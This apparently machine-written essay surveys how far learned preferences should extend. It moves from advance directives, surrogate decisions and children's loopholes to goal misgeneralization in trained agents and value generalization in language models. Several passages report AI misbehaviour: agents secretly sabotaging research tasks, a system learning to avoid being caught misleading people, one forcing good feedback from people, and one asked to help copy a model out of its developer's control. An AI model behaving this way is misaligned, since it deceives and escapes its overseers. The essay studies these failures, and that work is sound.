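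These answers don't seem to come from ignorance. Kim and colleagues assigned 212 of the participants to a day of expert talks and small-group discussion. Compared with people who only filled in the surveys, this group became slightly more willing to give leeway in three of the four cases, though not always at the same time. A month later, 71 percent of the group would give leeway even for gene transfer. The sample may be unusual, because only 29 percent of the eligible people the researchers reached agreed to take part. The survey also never defined "some leeway".

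Both studies are strong evidence that people differ in how closely they want others to follow their stated wishes. A system should therefore ask separately what people want and how much leeway it has. The explanations moderately support the second answer, because people expected their relatives to apply the same concerns to new facts. They are weak evidence about how much leeway people would give a machine, since everyone in the Michigan study was thinking of a close relative.

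Some directives state how much leeway they allow. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* describes one form that gives complete leeway because it is worded as guidance and not as a limit on the relative's authority. In the Netherlands, a doctor may depart from a directive for "well-founded reasons". In the United Kingdom, a directive doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that unanticipated circumstances exist. This looks like the fourth answer because it keeps the wish within the circumstances its author had in mind, except that the Mental Capacity Act, which covers England and Wales, also requires that the new circumstances would have affected the decision. A cure for the underlying disease might therefore cancel a refusal of ventilation, but a new brand of ventilator wouldn't. To tell such cases apart, doctors have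 to know why the patient refused.

The same paper discusses directives that ask doctors to stop life-sustaining treatment once the patient can't recognize her own children. Some patients who reach that point still seem serene, and even smile. Someone who wrote such a directive probably expected to be miserable by then, and may not have considered that she could lose her family in this way without misery. The third answer describes her situation well, because she treated the loss and the misery as one thing but only the loss has happened, and nobody can now ask her which one she meant.

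### How well relatives guess

Doctors usually ask a relative to decide as the patient would have. Researchers test how well this works by describing an illness to patients and asking what treatment they would want, then asking a relative to predict each answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined sixteen such studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other chosen representatives. The predictions were right 68 percent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had picked the representative, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

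In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) compared relatives' predictions of what patients would want with those of a simple rule. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment only if it offers at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. It uses no other information about the patient. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the relatives 78.4 percent.

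Both did better than 68 percent because the comparison included more of the easy questions. In one national survey, 75 percent of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so anyone who always predicts "no" will be right three times in four. On these questions, relatives who had known the patients for years were no more accurate than predictions based on polls.

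Some of the disagreement may arise because patients misreport their own wishes. As with the repeated comparisons of chat replies, 68 percent agreement would result if patients reported a settled wish correctly 80 percent of the time and relatives independently guessed it correctly just as often. Relatives may therefore guess patients' wishes correctly more than 68 percent of the time. But real decisions could be harder than imaginary ones, because relatives make them under stress and may not follow the medical details.

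These findings fairly strongly favor asking people while they can still answer. If a daughter who has talked with her father about his wishes gets a third of them wrong, we shouldn't expect a system with a few weeks of data to do much better in cases outside that data. The simple rule gives some support to the second answer, because it is based on what most people care about when they think about survival. A system could start from this general knowledge and ask each person where she differs.

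Kim and colleagues suggest another way to interpret the low accuracy. Most of their participants would let a relative go against their wishes, so an accurate prediction isn't what many people want most. They may want the decision made by someone who loves them and knows the facts of the situation. Shalowitz and colleagues say researchers don't yet know whether patients care more about which decision gets made or who makes it. To the extent that people care who decides, a system can predict the right treatment and still fail to give them what they want.

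### The letter of a request and its intent

During the Russian Revolution of 1917, officers ordered a line of Cossack cavalry to block several thousand marching mill workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses and kept still, as ordered, while the workers ducked underneath and marched on. *Loopholes*, a cognitive science paper, opens with this story as an example of people who know exactly what someone wants but do only what that person said.

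Children learn early to follow the words of a request while ignoring what the speaker meant. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 parents about 425 children aged three to eighteen. The parents reported that 60 percent of the children exploited loopholes or had done so in the past. One child, told to do some reading, read one sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to the other couch. Among children who had stopped, the behavior began at five or six on average, peaked at seven or eight and faded at nine or ten.

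The researchers then turned the parents' examples into nine short stories, each with three alternative endings in which the child either obeyed, refused or found a loophole. In a loophole ending, a girl whose mother asks her to put down a tablet might set it on the table and keep watching. Fifty-five adults rated the endings on scales from 0 to 3. They expected a loophole to get the child into less trouble than refusing would (by 0.65 points), upset the parent less (by 0.68) and strike the parent as funnier (by 0.77).

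In a pilot study of twenty children, those aged four to six expected a loophole to get a child into less trouble than refusing, by 0.61 points, and those aged six to ten expected a difference of 1.16 points. Some of the older children could explain the difference, saying that the child had done what her mother said but not what she meant. *Learning Loopholes* supports these results with four larger studies of 733 people in total. BOLD, a website about child development, reports that in one of these studies fifty children aged five to nine helped a story character to be "a little tricky or sneaky", and the older ones invented more loopholes.

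A child has to understand a request quite well to exploit a loophole in it. She must see what her mother wants, notice another reading that the words allow, and judge that she can get away with it. *Loopholes* found that people expect others to use loopholes mostly when the two sides want different things and refusing openly would have bad consequences. The studies are therefore strong evidence that people don't treat the literal wording of an everyday request as its limit, which counts against any system that does. They favor the second answer, but less strongly for new situations, because everybody knows why parents want toys off the floor and the children in these stories never had to work out an unfamiliar purpose.

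Experiments on rules give a different result. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought a rule's wording is enough to settle at least some cases, such as whether the ban covers an ordinary car. His critic Lon Fuller asked whether the rule would stop local patriots from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it won't run anyone over or disturb the peace. Fuller concluded that we can't tell what a rule covers without considering its purpose.

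Struchiner, Rodríguez Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested which view fits ordinary people. They compared cases that break a rule's wording but not its purpose with cases that do the reverse. Wording and purpose both affected whether people thought someone had broken the rule, but wording had the larger effect. People relied more on purpose when the conditions encouraged a quick reaction, and more on wording when the conditions encouraged careful analysis.

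In 2022 Hannikainen and colleagues reported a similar preference for a rule's wording across fifteen countries, though its strength varied a good deal. Legal experts stuck to the wording more than other people did. The researchers also had pairs of people play a game in which they couldn't talk to each other and earned more if they interpreted a rule the same way. This made them more literal. That makes sense, because two strangers can usually agree on what counts as a vehicle even if they disagree about what a park is for.

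The rule experiments and the loophole studies are compatible, because whether an action broke a rule is a separate question from whether it gave someone what they wanted. Someone can agree that an ambulance broke the rule against vehicles and still be glad that it drove in. A parent can agree that the child with the tablet technically did as she was told and still be annoyed. A system with a learned preference mostly needs to work out whether the person got what they wanted.

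The rule experiments are moderate evidence against a pure version of the second answer, in which an instruction's purpose fully replaces its wording. This evidence matters most when several people rely on the same instruction. If a family tells its cleaning robot to stay out of the study, the children will plan around those words, and the robot would surprise them if it went in whenever it judged that doing so wouldn't defeat the instruction's purpose. Someone who tells her own assistant to keep her evenings free has less need for it to follow her exact words, although she too may want to know in advance what it will do.

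As they get older, children also give a rule's purpose some weight apart from its wording. Bridgers and colleagues cite an experiment on children between four and ten. The older children were more likely to say that someone who broke the letter of a rule but kept to its spirit should be treated more leniently than someone who broke both. But the children were judging how to treat someone who had broken a rule, and an act can deserve leniency even when the rule still applies to it.

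### Carrying a reward to the next square

In a common experiment on search, a person clicks on squares in a grid to win points. Neighboring squares give similar numbers of points on average, so a person who finds a good square has reason to try the ones around it. In a 2018 study by Charley Wu, Eric Schulz and colleagues, the largest grids had 121 squares, and people had far too few clicks to try them all.

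The model that best described their choices carries what a person learns from one square over to others according to the curve

k(d) = e^(−d² / 2λ²),

where d is the distance between two squares and λ sets how far the lesson reaches. If λ is 2, a square two steps away gets a weight of 0.61. If λ is 1, it gets only 0.14. From these weights the model computes an expected payoff m for every square and a measure of uncertainty s, and it favors squares with a high value of

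m + βs,

where β is the person's appetite for exploring. Suppose a square next to a known winner has an expected payoff of 60 with an uncertainty of 5, and a distant one has an expected payoff of 50 with an uncertainty of 20. If β is 0.5, the nearby square wins by 62.5 to 60. If β is 1, the distant square wins by 70 to 65.

The researchers had generated many of the grids with a known λ, so they could compare it with the λ that best fitted each person's choices. People typically behaved as if λ were smaller than it was, which means they generalized less than the task warranted. In simulations this was often harmless or even helpful, and assuming too little similarity generally did less damage than assuming too much. A searcher who overestimates λ may give up on a whole region after two or three bad squares, while one who underestimates it wastes a few clicks on squares she could have predicted.

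In a 2019 study by Schulz, Wu and colleagues, children between seven and eleven generalized even less than adults and explored more. The review by Wu and colleagues describes later work on people aged five to fifty-five, in which strategies changed a lot during childhood and stabilized in adulthood. The researchers ran several optimization algorithms on the same problem, and none found strategies that were reliably better than the adults'.

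People also have some idea of how far their experience applies. In other studies the review describes, participants predicted the payoffs of options they hadn't tried and rated their confidence. The model researchers had fitted to people's choices also predicted these judgments.

The search experiments are good evidence that the first answer describes people, at least when similar options give similar rewards. They are only weak evidence that it is a good guide to someone's wishes, because they gave neighboring options similar rewards by design, and nothing guarantees that a person's preferences follow the same pattern. The consequences of undergeneralizing also differ. A cautious searcher loses a click, but a system that fails to extend a patient's refusal of surgery to a slightly different operation could do far more harm than one that extends the refusal too far and delays the operation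 to ask. The finding that people undergeneralize therefore doesn't justify making every system do the same.

### Learning what someone else likes

A system has to learn about someone else's rewards, whereas a person searching a grid learns about her own. Young children also have to learn what other people like, and at first they wrongly assume that others share their tastes. In 1997 Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik let toddlers try crackers and raw broccoli, and nearly all of them preferred the crackers. An adult then tasted both foods. With some children she acted delighted by the broccoli and disgusted by the crackers, then held out her hand and asked for some food. Fourteen-month-olds usually gave her crackers anyway, while eighteen-month-olds usually gave her the food she had liked.

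Preschoolers can also tell a preference from a lack of choice. In a 2010 experiment, Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman showed them a toy squirrel that took five objects of the same kind from a box. All the objects in the box were of that kind for some children, half were for others, and only 18 percent were for the rest. The rarer the kind, the more likely children were to conclude that the squirrel liked it and to offer the squirrel another one. This is because a squirrel that grabbed objects at random would take five of that kind every time from the first box, about once in 32 tries from the second, and about once in 5,300 from the third. Liking the objects is by far the best explanation only in the third case.

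Children also limit how far a taste extends. In a study by Christine Fawcett and Lori Markson, also from 2010, two-year-olds saw two adults, one of whom liked the same toys they did. The children then chose between hidden items, each the favorite of one adult. They tended to pick the favorite of the adult who shared their taste, but not when the new items came from an unrelated category. The children apparently took a shared taste in toys as a reason to trust someone about another toy, but not about everything else.

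The three experiments moderately favor the first answer, with two additions that it needs anyway. The children paid attention to how the examples had come about, and they extended a preference to the edge of a category instead of letting it fade gradually with distance. But they were making simple choices about toys and snacks, where a mistake does almost no harm. The youngest toddlers also show the risk of building a system on general knowledge of what people like. The simple rule about life-saving treatment worked very well with that knowledge, but relying on it would have meant offering crackers to the person who liked broccoli.

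### Wishes that depend on how someone asks

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that how the question is asked affects the result. So far we have assumed instead that a person already has a wish, which other people may find or miss.

The best-known evidence comes from bets that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein used in 1971. One pair looked like this:

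| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | +$3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | +$3.94 |

Many people offered two such bets choose the safe one, but put a higher price on the long shot when they price each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. The usual explanation is that being asked for a price draws people's attention to the amounts of money, so the $16 influences them more than it does in a direct choice. Carelessness can't fully explain these reversals, because it should produce them in both directions about equally often, and the opposite reversal was much rarer.

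If a person ranks two bets differently depending on how the question is asked, there may be no fact about which one they preferred beforehand. The same could be true of the scope of a wish. A patient may say no when asked "Would you want this treatment?" and also say no when asked "Would you want us to let you die without it?" A system that looked for the limit of her wish would then find two limits, and neither has to be a mistake about a limit she already had.

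The discussion days in Michigan raise this problem in a more realistic setting. Besides changing how much leeway people gave, the discussions made them more willing to take part in all four studies, by 0.21 to 0.30 points on a four-point scale compared with people who had only filled in the surveys. Most of the increase lasted at least a month. A third group, who received the experts' slides in the mail, showed no such change. The discussion may have helped people discover what they had wanted all along, or it may have given them a new wish, and the data fit both accounts. If someone had signed a directive on the morning of the discussion and lost the ability to decide that night, her relatives could not have known which was true of her.

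Patients sometimes say they don't know what they want. In *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, David Wendler, one of the researchers behind the review of relatives' predictions, observes that predictions are wrong most often for illnesses that radically alter a person's mind, such as Alzheimer's disease. People are also unsure of their own preferences about those conditions. If a daughter fails to predict her father's wish about dementia, the reason may be that he doesn't have one.

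This effect has limits. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, so a small push can change which one people prefer. No wording would make many people prefer four dollars to four hundred, or make Fiona happy about the poisoned minnow. Constructed preferences also aren't arbitrary. People can say whether they would like tea-flavored jelly without having tasted it, presumably because they know what they think of tea and of jelly. Someone else who knew both opinions could make a fair guess at their answer.

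A learned preference therefore has a correct scope in many cases, but not all. If a person would say the same thing however she was asked, a system that acts otherwise has made a mistake, and any of the four answers might have helped to avoid it. If her response depends on how she is asked, there is no single correct limit for the system to estimate, and more data about her past choices won't produce one. This is probably more common in unfamiliar cases, because people haven't yet had a reason to make up their minds about them.

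This strongly supports the part of the fourth answer in which a system asks the person to decide instead of guessing. It also counts against assuming that her reply reveals a wish she already had. As with the stand-in's two meetings, a hospital could ask a patient about the same treatment in two ways, once describing what it might save and once describing what it would put her through. If her answers conflict, the doctors should show her both and let her choose while she still can.

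## When a trained system carries the wrong goal into new settings

So far, the difficulty has been finding out what a person wants. But a trained system can also go wrong when its designers know exactly what they want and reward only that. Suppose the woman's assistant earned good ratings for declining colleagues' evening invitations, and every rating was correct. It may still decline the hospital's call.

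*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization by how a system behaves in a new setting. The system is still capable of achieving the intended goal, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would be enough to make it do so, but it fails to. Its behavior instead fits another goal that its training behavior also fitted. The system doesn't need to represent this other goal or want anything.

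One of their cases shows how pursuing the wrong goal differs from losing competence. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from game to game, gaining points for the right sphere and losing points for a wrong one. During training, a partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which is a loss of competence. When they instead gave it a partner that always chose wrong spheres, it skillfully followed that partner around every obstacle and kept losing points, doing far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent's input included its own score, so it had the information it needed to stop.

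Greater competence can make this kind of failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of the world and a flawed idea of what is rewarding. If engineers improve only the model of the world, the system gets better at planning how to reach the wrong goal.

A badly specified reward is a separate problem from goal misgeneralization, in which the system scores poorly on the reward that trained it. If developers rewarded the assistant for the number of empty hours on the woman's calendar, refusing the hospital would earn a high score, and the fault would be in the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen at once, since a system can misgeneralize a goal that its designers had already described badly.

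### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth ten points, and nothing else scores. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

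An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often it would miss if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed somewhat less often than that, so they may not have ignored the coin completely. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agent, it scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

Randomizing the coin's position in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agents go for it much more reliably, and doing so in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in only the last fifth of the level could then find them in any position.

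Either of two wrong goals, going right or reaching the wall, could explain the agent's original behavior. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. The network also had a critic, a component that estimates how many points are still to come and helps train the component that chooses moves. The critic's estimate, however, was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Someone who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall and predicted its behavior wrongly.

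### What an ideal learner would have concluded

At least three goals fit all the training levels. They come apart once the coin moves.

| Situation | "Reach the coin" | "Go to the right end" | "Reach a coin at the right end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right end, agent there too | Reward | Reward | Reward |
| Coin in the middle, agent at the coin | Reward | No reward | No reward |
| Coin in the middle, agent at the right end | No reward | Reward | No reward |

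The size principle seems to favor the last goal, because it is the narrowest. Suppose the coin and the agent can each be in any of ten places in a level, which gives 100 combinations. "Reach the coin" covers ten of these, "go to the right end" also covers ten (one of them shared), and "reach a coin at the right end" covers only the shared one. If someone had drawn the training examples at random from the rewarded combinations, each example would favor the narrow goal by 10 to 1, and three would favor it by 1,000 to 1. The learner would soon be almost certain that reaching a coin in the middle brings no reward.

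But the designers put every coin at the right regardless of the goal, so this is weak sampling, and the levels favor none of the three goals. "Reach the coin" and "go to the right end" are also the same size, so even under strong sampling, 100,000 levels would leave the odds between them unchanged. A learner that began with equal confidence in all three goals should still give each a probability of one third when it first sees a coin in the middle. Since it would have no reason to prefer the coin to the right end, it would have good reason to ask which goal was intended.

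The trained agent moved right. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent signs of progress, and moving right doesn't require recognizing a coin. The network and its training method therefore favored some goals over others, as a prior probability would, though nobody had chosen that prior.

An ideal learner would also correct the mistake faster, because a single level that rewards reaching a coin in the middle rules out both wrong goals. The 2 percent in the experiment came to about 2,000 levels, and the researchers didn't try fewer. Ordinary training needs many such levels because it adjusts a network to raise its average score. If only one level in a thousand distinguishes the goals, an agent that always goes right loses at most a thousandth of the available points. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues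 (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove more generally that an agent with the wrong goal can count as fully trained if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

Chance can decide which goal an agent ends up with. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, apparently because it had learned the color and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem, although only the random seed differed between their training runs. Computer images make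 yellow by combining red and green. The researchers propose that some agents had learned to find the yellow line by its green component and others by its red, which a designer choosing between "color" and "shape" would not have considered.

### Predicting the goal from the training

If the wrong goal depends on such details, designers will want to predict it before they release a system. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each goal had a color and a shape, such as a red cross, and many agents had a second stage of training with a different goal. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects whose color or shape had never been part of a goal.

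The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in training required them to be. Among the 108 agents that trained with no other objects in the maze, giving each object a single score predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually mattered more than color, whereas color had seemed to matter more to the agent with the yellow line, so a pattern found in one experiment may not hold in the next.

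Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these scores from an agent's training history. Leaving out some complications, an object the agent has never trained on gets the score

score of the trained goal × (weight of the features they share / weight of all the goal's features).

Suppose shape has a weight of 3, color has a weight of 1, and training on a red cross brings its score to 4. A blue cross then scores 3 and a red diamond scores 1. If the agent next trains on red diamonds until they also score 4, the diamond shape gains 2.25 of the missing 3 points and red gains 0.75, the same 3-to-1 ratio. The cross shape keeps its 3 points, so the agent would still prefer a blue cross, at 3, to a blue diamond, at 2.25.

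The real agents showed the same pattern. What they learned in the first stage persisted through the second, and the new feature gained less when the two goals shared another feature. The formula also measures similarity, like those in the first answer, but it reflects which objects the network treats alike, and a person might group them differently. The evidence comes from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' behavior almost as well as the full one, so the order explains only a small part of it.

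Language models that work as agents also go through several stages of training, but it is harder to tell which of their failures count as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early chat model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had trained mostly on innocent questions and learned to be informative whatever the request. But its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so training may have rewarded such advice. Anthropic later described AI agents that secretly sabotaged research tasks they objected to. To classify such a case, we would need to know whether training had discouraged the behavior, accidentally rewarded it or never covered it.

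### Whether the system misgeneralized anything

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), AI safety researcher Nate Soares objects to the term. He imagines two systems that tell jokes, buy flowers and listen to people's troubles during training. The first has a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases, but once it is powerful, it locks everyone in a cell and drugs them. The second never had happiness as a goal, only a mixture of other goals, such as getting energy and memory, that happened to produce kind behavior in training but not later.

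Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is misleading for both systems, but especially for the one with mixed goals. He compares that system to our ancestors, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants. The concept of reproductive success had never guided them, so when people invented condoms, they weren't extending that concept incorrectly. He also worries that people may assume a smarter system will understand what we mean by happiness, which is probably true, and forget that it also has to act on that understanding.

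Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, replied that "generalization" can simply mean that a system gets feedback in some situations and then acts in others. The "mis" reflects the programmer's point of view, as when she says that her software did the wrong thing. Another commenter answered that the word still suggests there is one natural, correct way to generalize. The commenter proposed "malgeneralization" but worried that people would take it to mean malicious. One of the researchers behind the CoinRun paper would use "misgeneralization" only for the system with mixed goals. He argued that if the reward was for making people happy, and the drugged prisoners count as happy, then the other system is scoring well on its reward, and the fault is in the reward.

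Byrnes seems right about the word. We judge a learned preference by what the person wants, so we can call an extension wrong even if the network was perfectly consistent by its own standards. But Soares's distinction affects the remedy. If the assistant has a concept of the woman's rest that fails in strange cases, its designers can try to improve that concept, as the third answer recommends. They can't do that if the assistant has only a collection of habits that used to leave her rested.

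### Correcting too much and too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that correcting a system's desires has dangers of its own. He considers a future system that works somewhat like a brain, with one process that learns facts about the world and another that adjusts the system's desires to fit a reward. If the adjustment stops too early, the desires may fit only the situations the system has met, which is goal misgeneralization. If it continues indefinitely, the desires fit the reward ever more closely, including its mistakes. For example, a system rewarded through human feedback could learn to force people to give good feedback.

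Suppose the woman rates her assistant every Friday. If it stops learning from her ratings in November, it may never learn how she wants it to handle the trip to Tokyo. But if it keeps learning for years, it may discover that she rates it higher in weeks when she doesn't hear about the calls it refused.

Byrnes doubts that there is always a right moment to stop training, after the system has learned what we meant but before it has learned to exploit the reward. The intended desire may not be the simpler one, so a system might learn the wrong desire from the start. For example, "don't get caught misleading people" could be easier to learn than "don't mislead people", since getting caught immediately affects how people react.

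Byrnes finds it more promising to block some corrections and allow others. He suspects that human compassion works a little like this. We learn what hurts people mostly when they are in front of us, and we don't unlearn it when we could harm them unnoticed. A system might similarly keep what it learned under close supervision and not let unsupervised successes overwrite it. But what it keeps must still apply to situations that nobody foresaw. People can consult their own feelings when they ask whether some strange future would be good for humanity, and Byrnes thinks a machine with a fixed concept of human flourishing would have nothing comparable. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that current models already reason about unfamiliar moral cases with intuitions absorbed from human writing. Byrnes offers no solution, and his argument concerns a design that nobody has built, but the two dangers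 he describes are familiar from existing systems.

### Training on cases that separate the goals

Broader training is the most direct remedy, and CoinRun shows that it can work. The difficulty is finding the levels that matter when they are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a method based on *regret*, the difference between the best score possible in a level and the score the agent gets. In one of their games, a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. The method runs roughly as follows:

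1. A program generates levels and estimates the agent's regret in each. If the agent always runs to the corner, its regret is 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when the cheese is somewhere else that it could have reached.
2. The program stores the levels with the highest regret.
3. The agent trains on the stored levels.
4. As the agent improves on them, its regret falls and other levels take their place.

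A rare level with the cheese elsewhere therefore keeps coming up until the agent learns to look for cheese. With ordinary training, agents in two of the three games pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10 percent of the levels separated it from the right one. In the third game, 1 percent was enough. Every version of the regret method worked at 1 percent in the game with the corner. The most advanced version, which also edited stored levels and used a separate program to calculate the best possible scores, remained reliable in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

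But designers usually can't calculate the best possible score. When the advanced version had to estimate it from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys to open chests. High scores are hard to reach by luck in the levels that distinguish the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests, so the program underestimated how much better the agent could do.

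The method also requires a correct reward in the unusual levels. This is easy to specify when the goal is cheese, but to train the woman's assistant on hospital calls, the developers must already know that she wants to take them. They also have to think of the situation or have a program that can produce it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life by booking restaurants. More data from 2018 would not have included a case where the user preferred to meet friends by video.

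*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes a similar remedy for language models. Developers would add high-stakes decisions to training, such as whether to help a persuasive user copy the model out of its developer's control, and would vary the details that shouldn't matter. The essay compares this to training a network to recognize forks with three and five tines. A fork with four tines is then a fairly safe test, but one with six is outside the range the network has seen. The proposal could backfire if the new examples contradict the rest of training. A system trained to seek power at every turn, and then to say that it was only a helpful assistant, might reason that the last lesson was false. The essay calls for experiments, since little work has tested the idea on alignment directly.

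### Keeping several goals and asking

A system could instead learn several goals that fit its training and watch for cases where they disagree. Shah and colleagues give an example with flights. Alice has twice chosen a nonstop night flight over flights with a stop. Two of the many scoring rules that fit her choices are

−1 × price − 5 × stops − 3 × night, and

+1 × price − 5 × stops + 2 × night.

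Alice's true preferences follow the rule with all minus signs. The other rule favors expensive flights at night, but both rules choose correctly in the training examples because stops outweigh price and time of day. Suppose she then has to choose between two nonstop flights, a $500 day flight and an $800 night flight. With prices in hundreds of dollars, her own rule scores them −5 and −11, and the other rule scores them 5 and 10. An assistant that had kept both rules would detect that they favor different flights and could ask her which one she prefers.

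*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to the game with the coin. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, which turned out to correspond to reaching the right end and reaching the coin. The agent could then either pursue the average of the two or show a person a typical high-scoring image for each and ask which was correct. The researchers trained the agent further on the chosen reward and tested it on 50,000 levels.

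| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that pursued the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent that asked a person once | 71.70% |

Asking a person one question thus did about six percentage points better than averaging. The result supports the fourth answer and shows that a system can find the right question to ask without any reward from the new setting. But it is far from the solution announced in the paper's title. The algorithm belongs to the company where two of the researchers worked, and the researchers don't describe how it finds its candidates. They tested it on one game, where two candidates were enough and one of them was right. The best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Without a comparison agent trained on randomly placed coins, we can't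 tell how many of those levels were too hard.

In a richer task, many more than two goals will fit the data. Shah and colleagues warn that a system that acts only when all the candidate goals agree may hardly ever act, while the behavior of one that weighs them by probability depends on the probabilities it started with. Both approaches work only if at least one candidate is close to what the person wants.

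Training also has to teach a system when to ask questions, and a system can misgeneralize that lesson too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model from 2021, ten examples of working out sums such as j + o − 6 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Each example had two unknowns. The model did well on sums with one or three, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked, "What's 6?"

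## What decides how far training spreads in language models

The game-playing agents started out knowing nothing about coins or cheese. A language model has already read a great deal about what people want, and why, before developers *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. It might therefore apply a lesson to new cases more as a person would. Suppose developers fine-tune the woman's assistant to turn down colleagues gently. It may become gentler with recruiters too, because turning them down is a similar task. It may learn the reason, that a blunt refusal can hurt, and become more tactful when telling the woman about her own mistakes. Or it may start accepting meetings it should refuse, an unwanted effect that few people would have predicted.

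### Sixty-six values, one at a time

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measures how training spreads among 66 values from Claude's Constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work even when praise would be easier, and answering computer security questions without assuming bad intentions. The researchers fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. They then tested every fine-tuned model on all 66 values, using 11,188 situations in which two values conflict. In one, a gardener who has read contradictory advice about pruning roses before a frost demands a definite yes or no, so the model can't both answer plainly and admit its uncertainty.

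Let a be how well a model follows some value before the training and a′ how well it does afterwards, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The generalization score is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the model improves, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it gets worse.

Suppose a model starts at 0.6 on respecting people's choices. If training it on honesty raises this to 0.8, it has closed half of the remaining gap, and the score is 0.5. If the training lowers it to 0.3, the model has lost half of its starting value, and the score is −0.5. An older formula divided every change by 1 − a, where a is the starting value. It would have scored a fall from 0.9 to 0.45 as −4.5 instead of −0.5, and a few such results would have outweighed the rest.

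On average, training closed 26 to 42 percent of the gap for the value it targeted, depending on the model and the method. It also changed the other values a good deal. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the average score was 0.33 for the trained value, and the average change in the other values was 0.18, counting rises and falls alike. The worst single score was −0.79.

Training spread in much the same pattern across models. When the researchers trained two models with the same method, their scores correlated at 0.87 or higher. When they compared a method that imitates good answers with one that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the scores correlated at 0.69 at most, even within a single model. The training method seems to matter more than which of these models developers train, but the two methods also used different examples, which could explain the difference.

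Liu and colleagues then looked for something that could have predicted the scores before any training. For one candidate, they ran a short definition of each value through a standard program that places texts with similar meanings close together. Other candidates used the model itself. The model wrote answers supporting and opposing each value, and the researchers recorded its *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes text. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of answer gives each value a direction inside the model, and two values count as similar if their directions are close.

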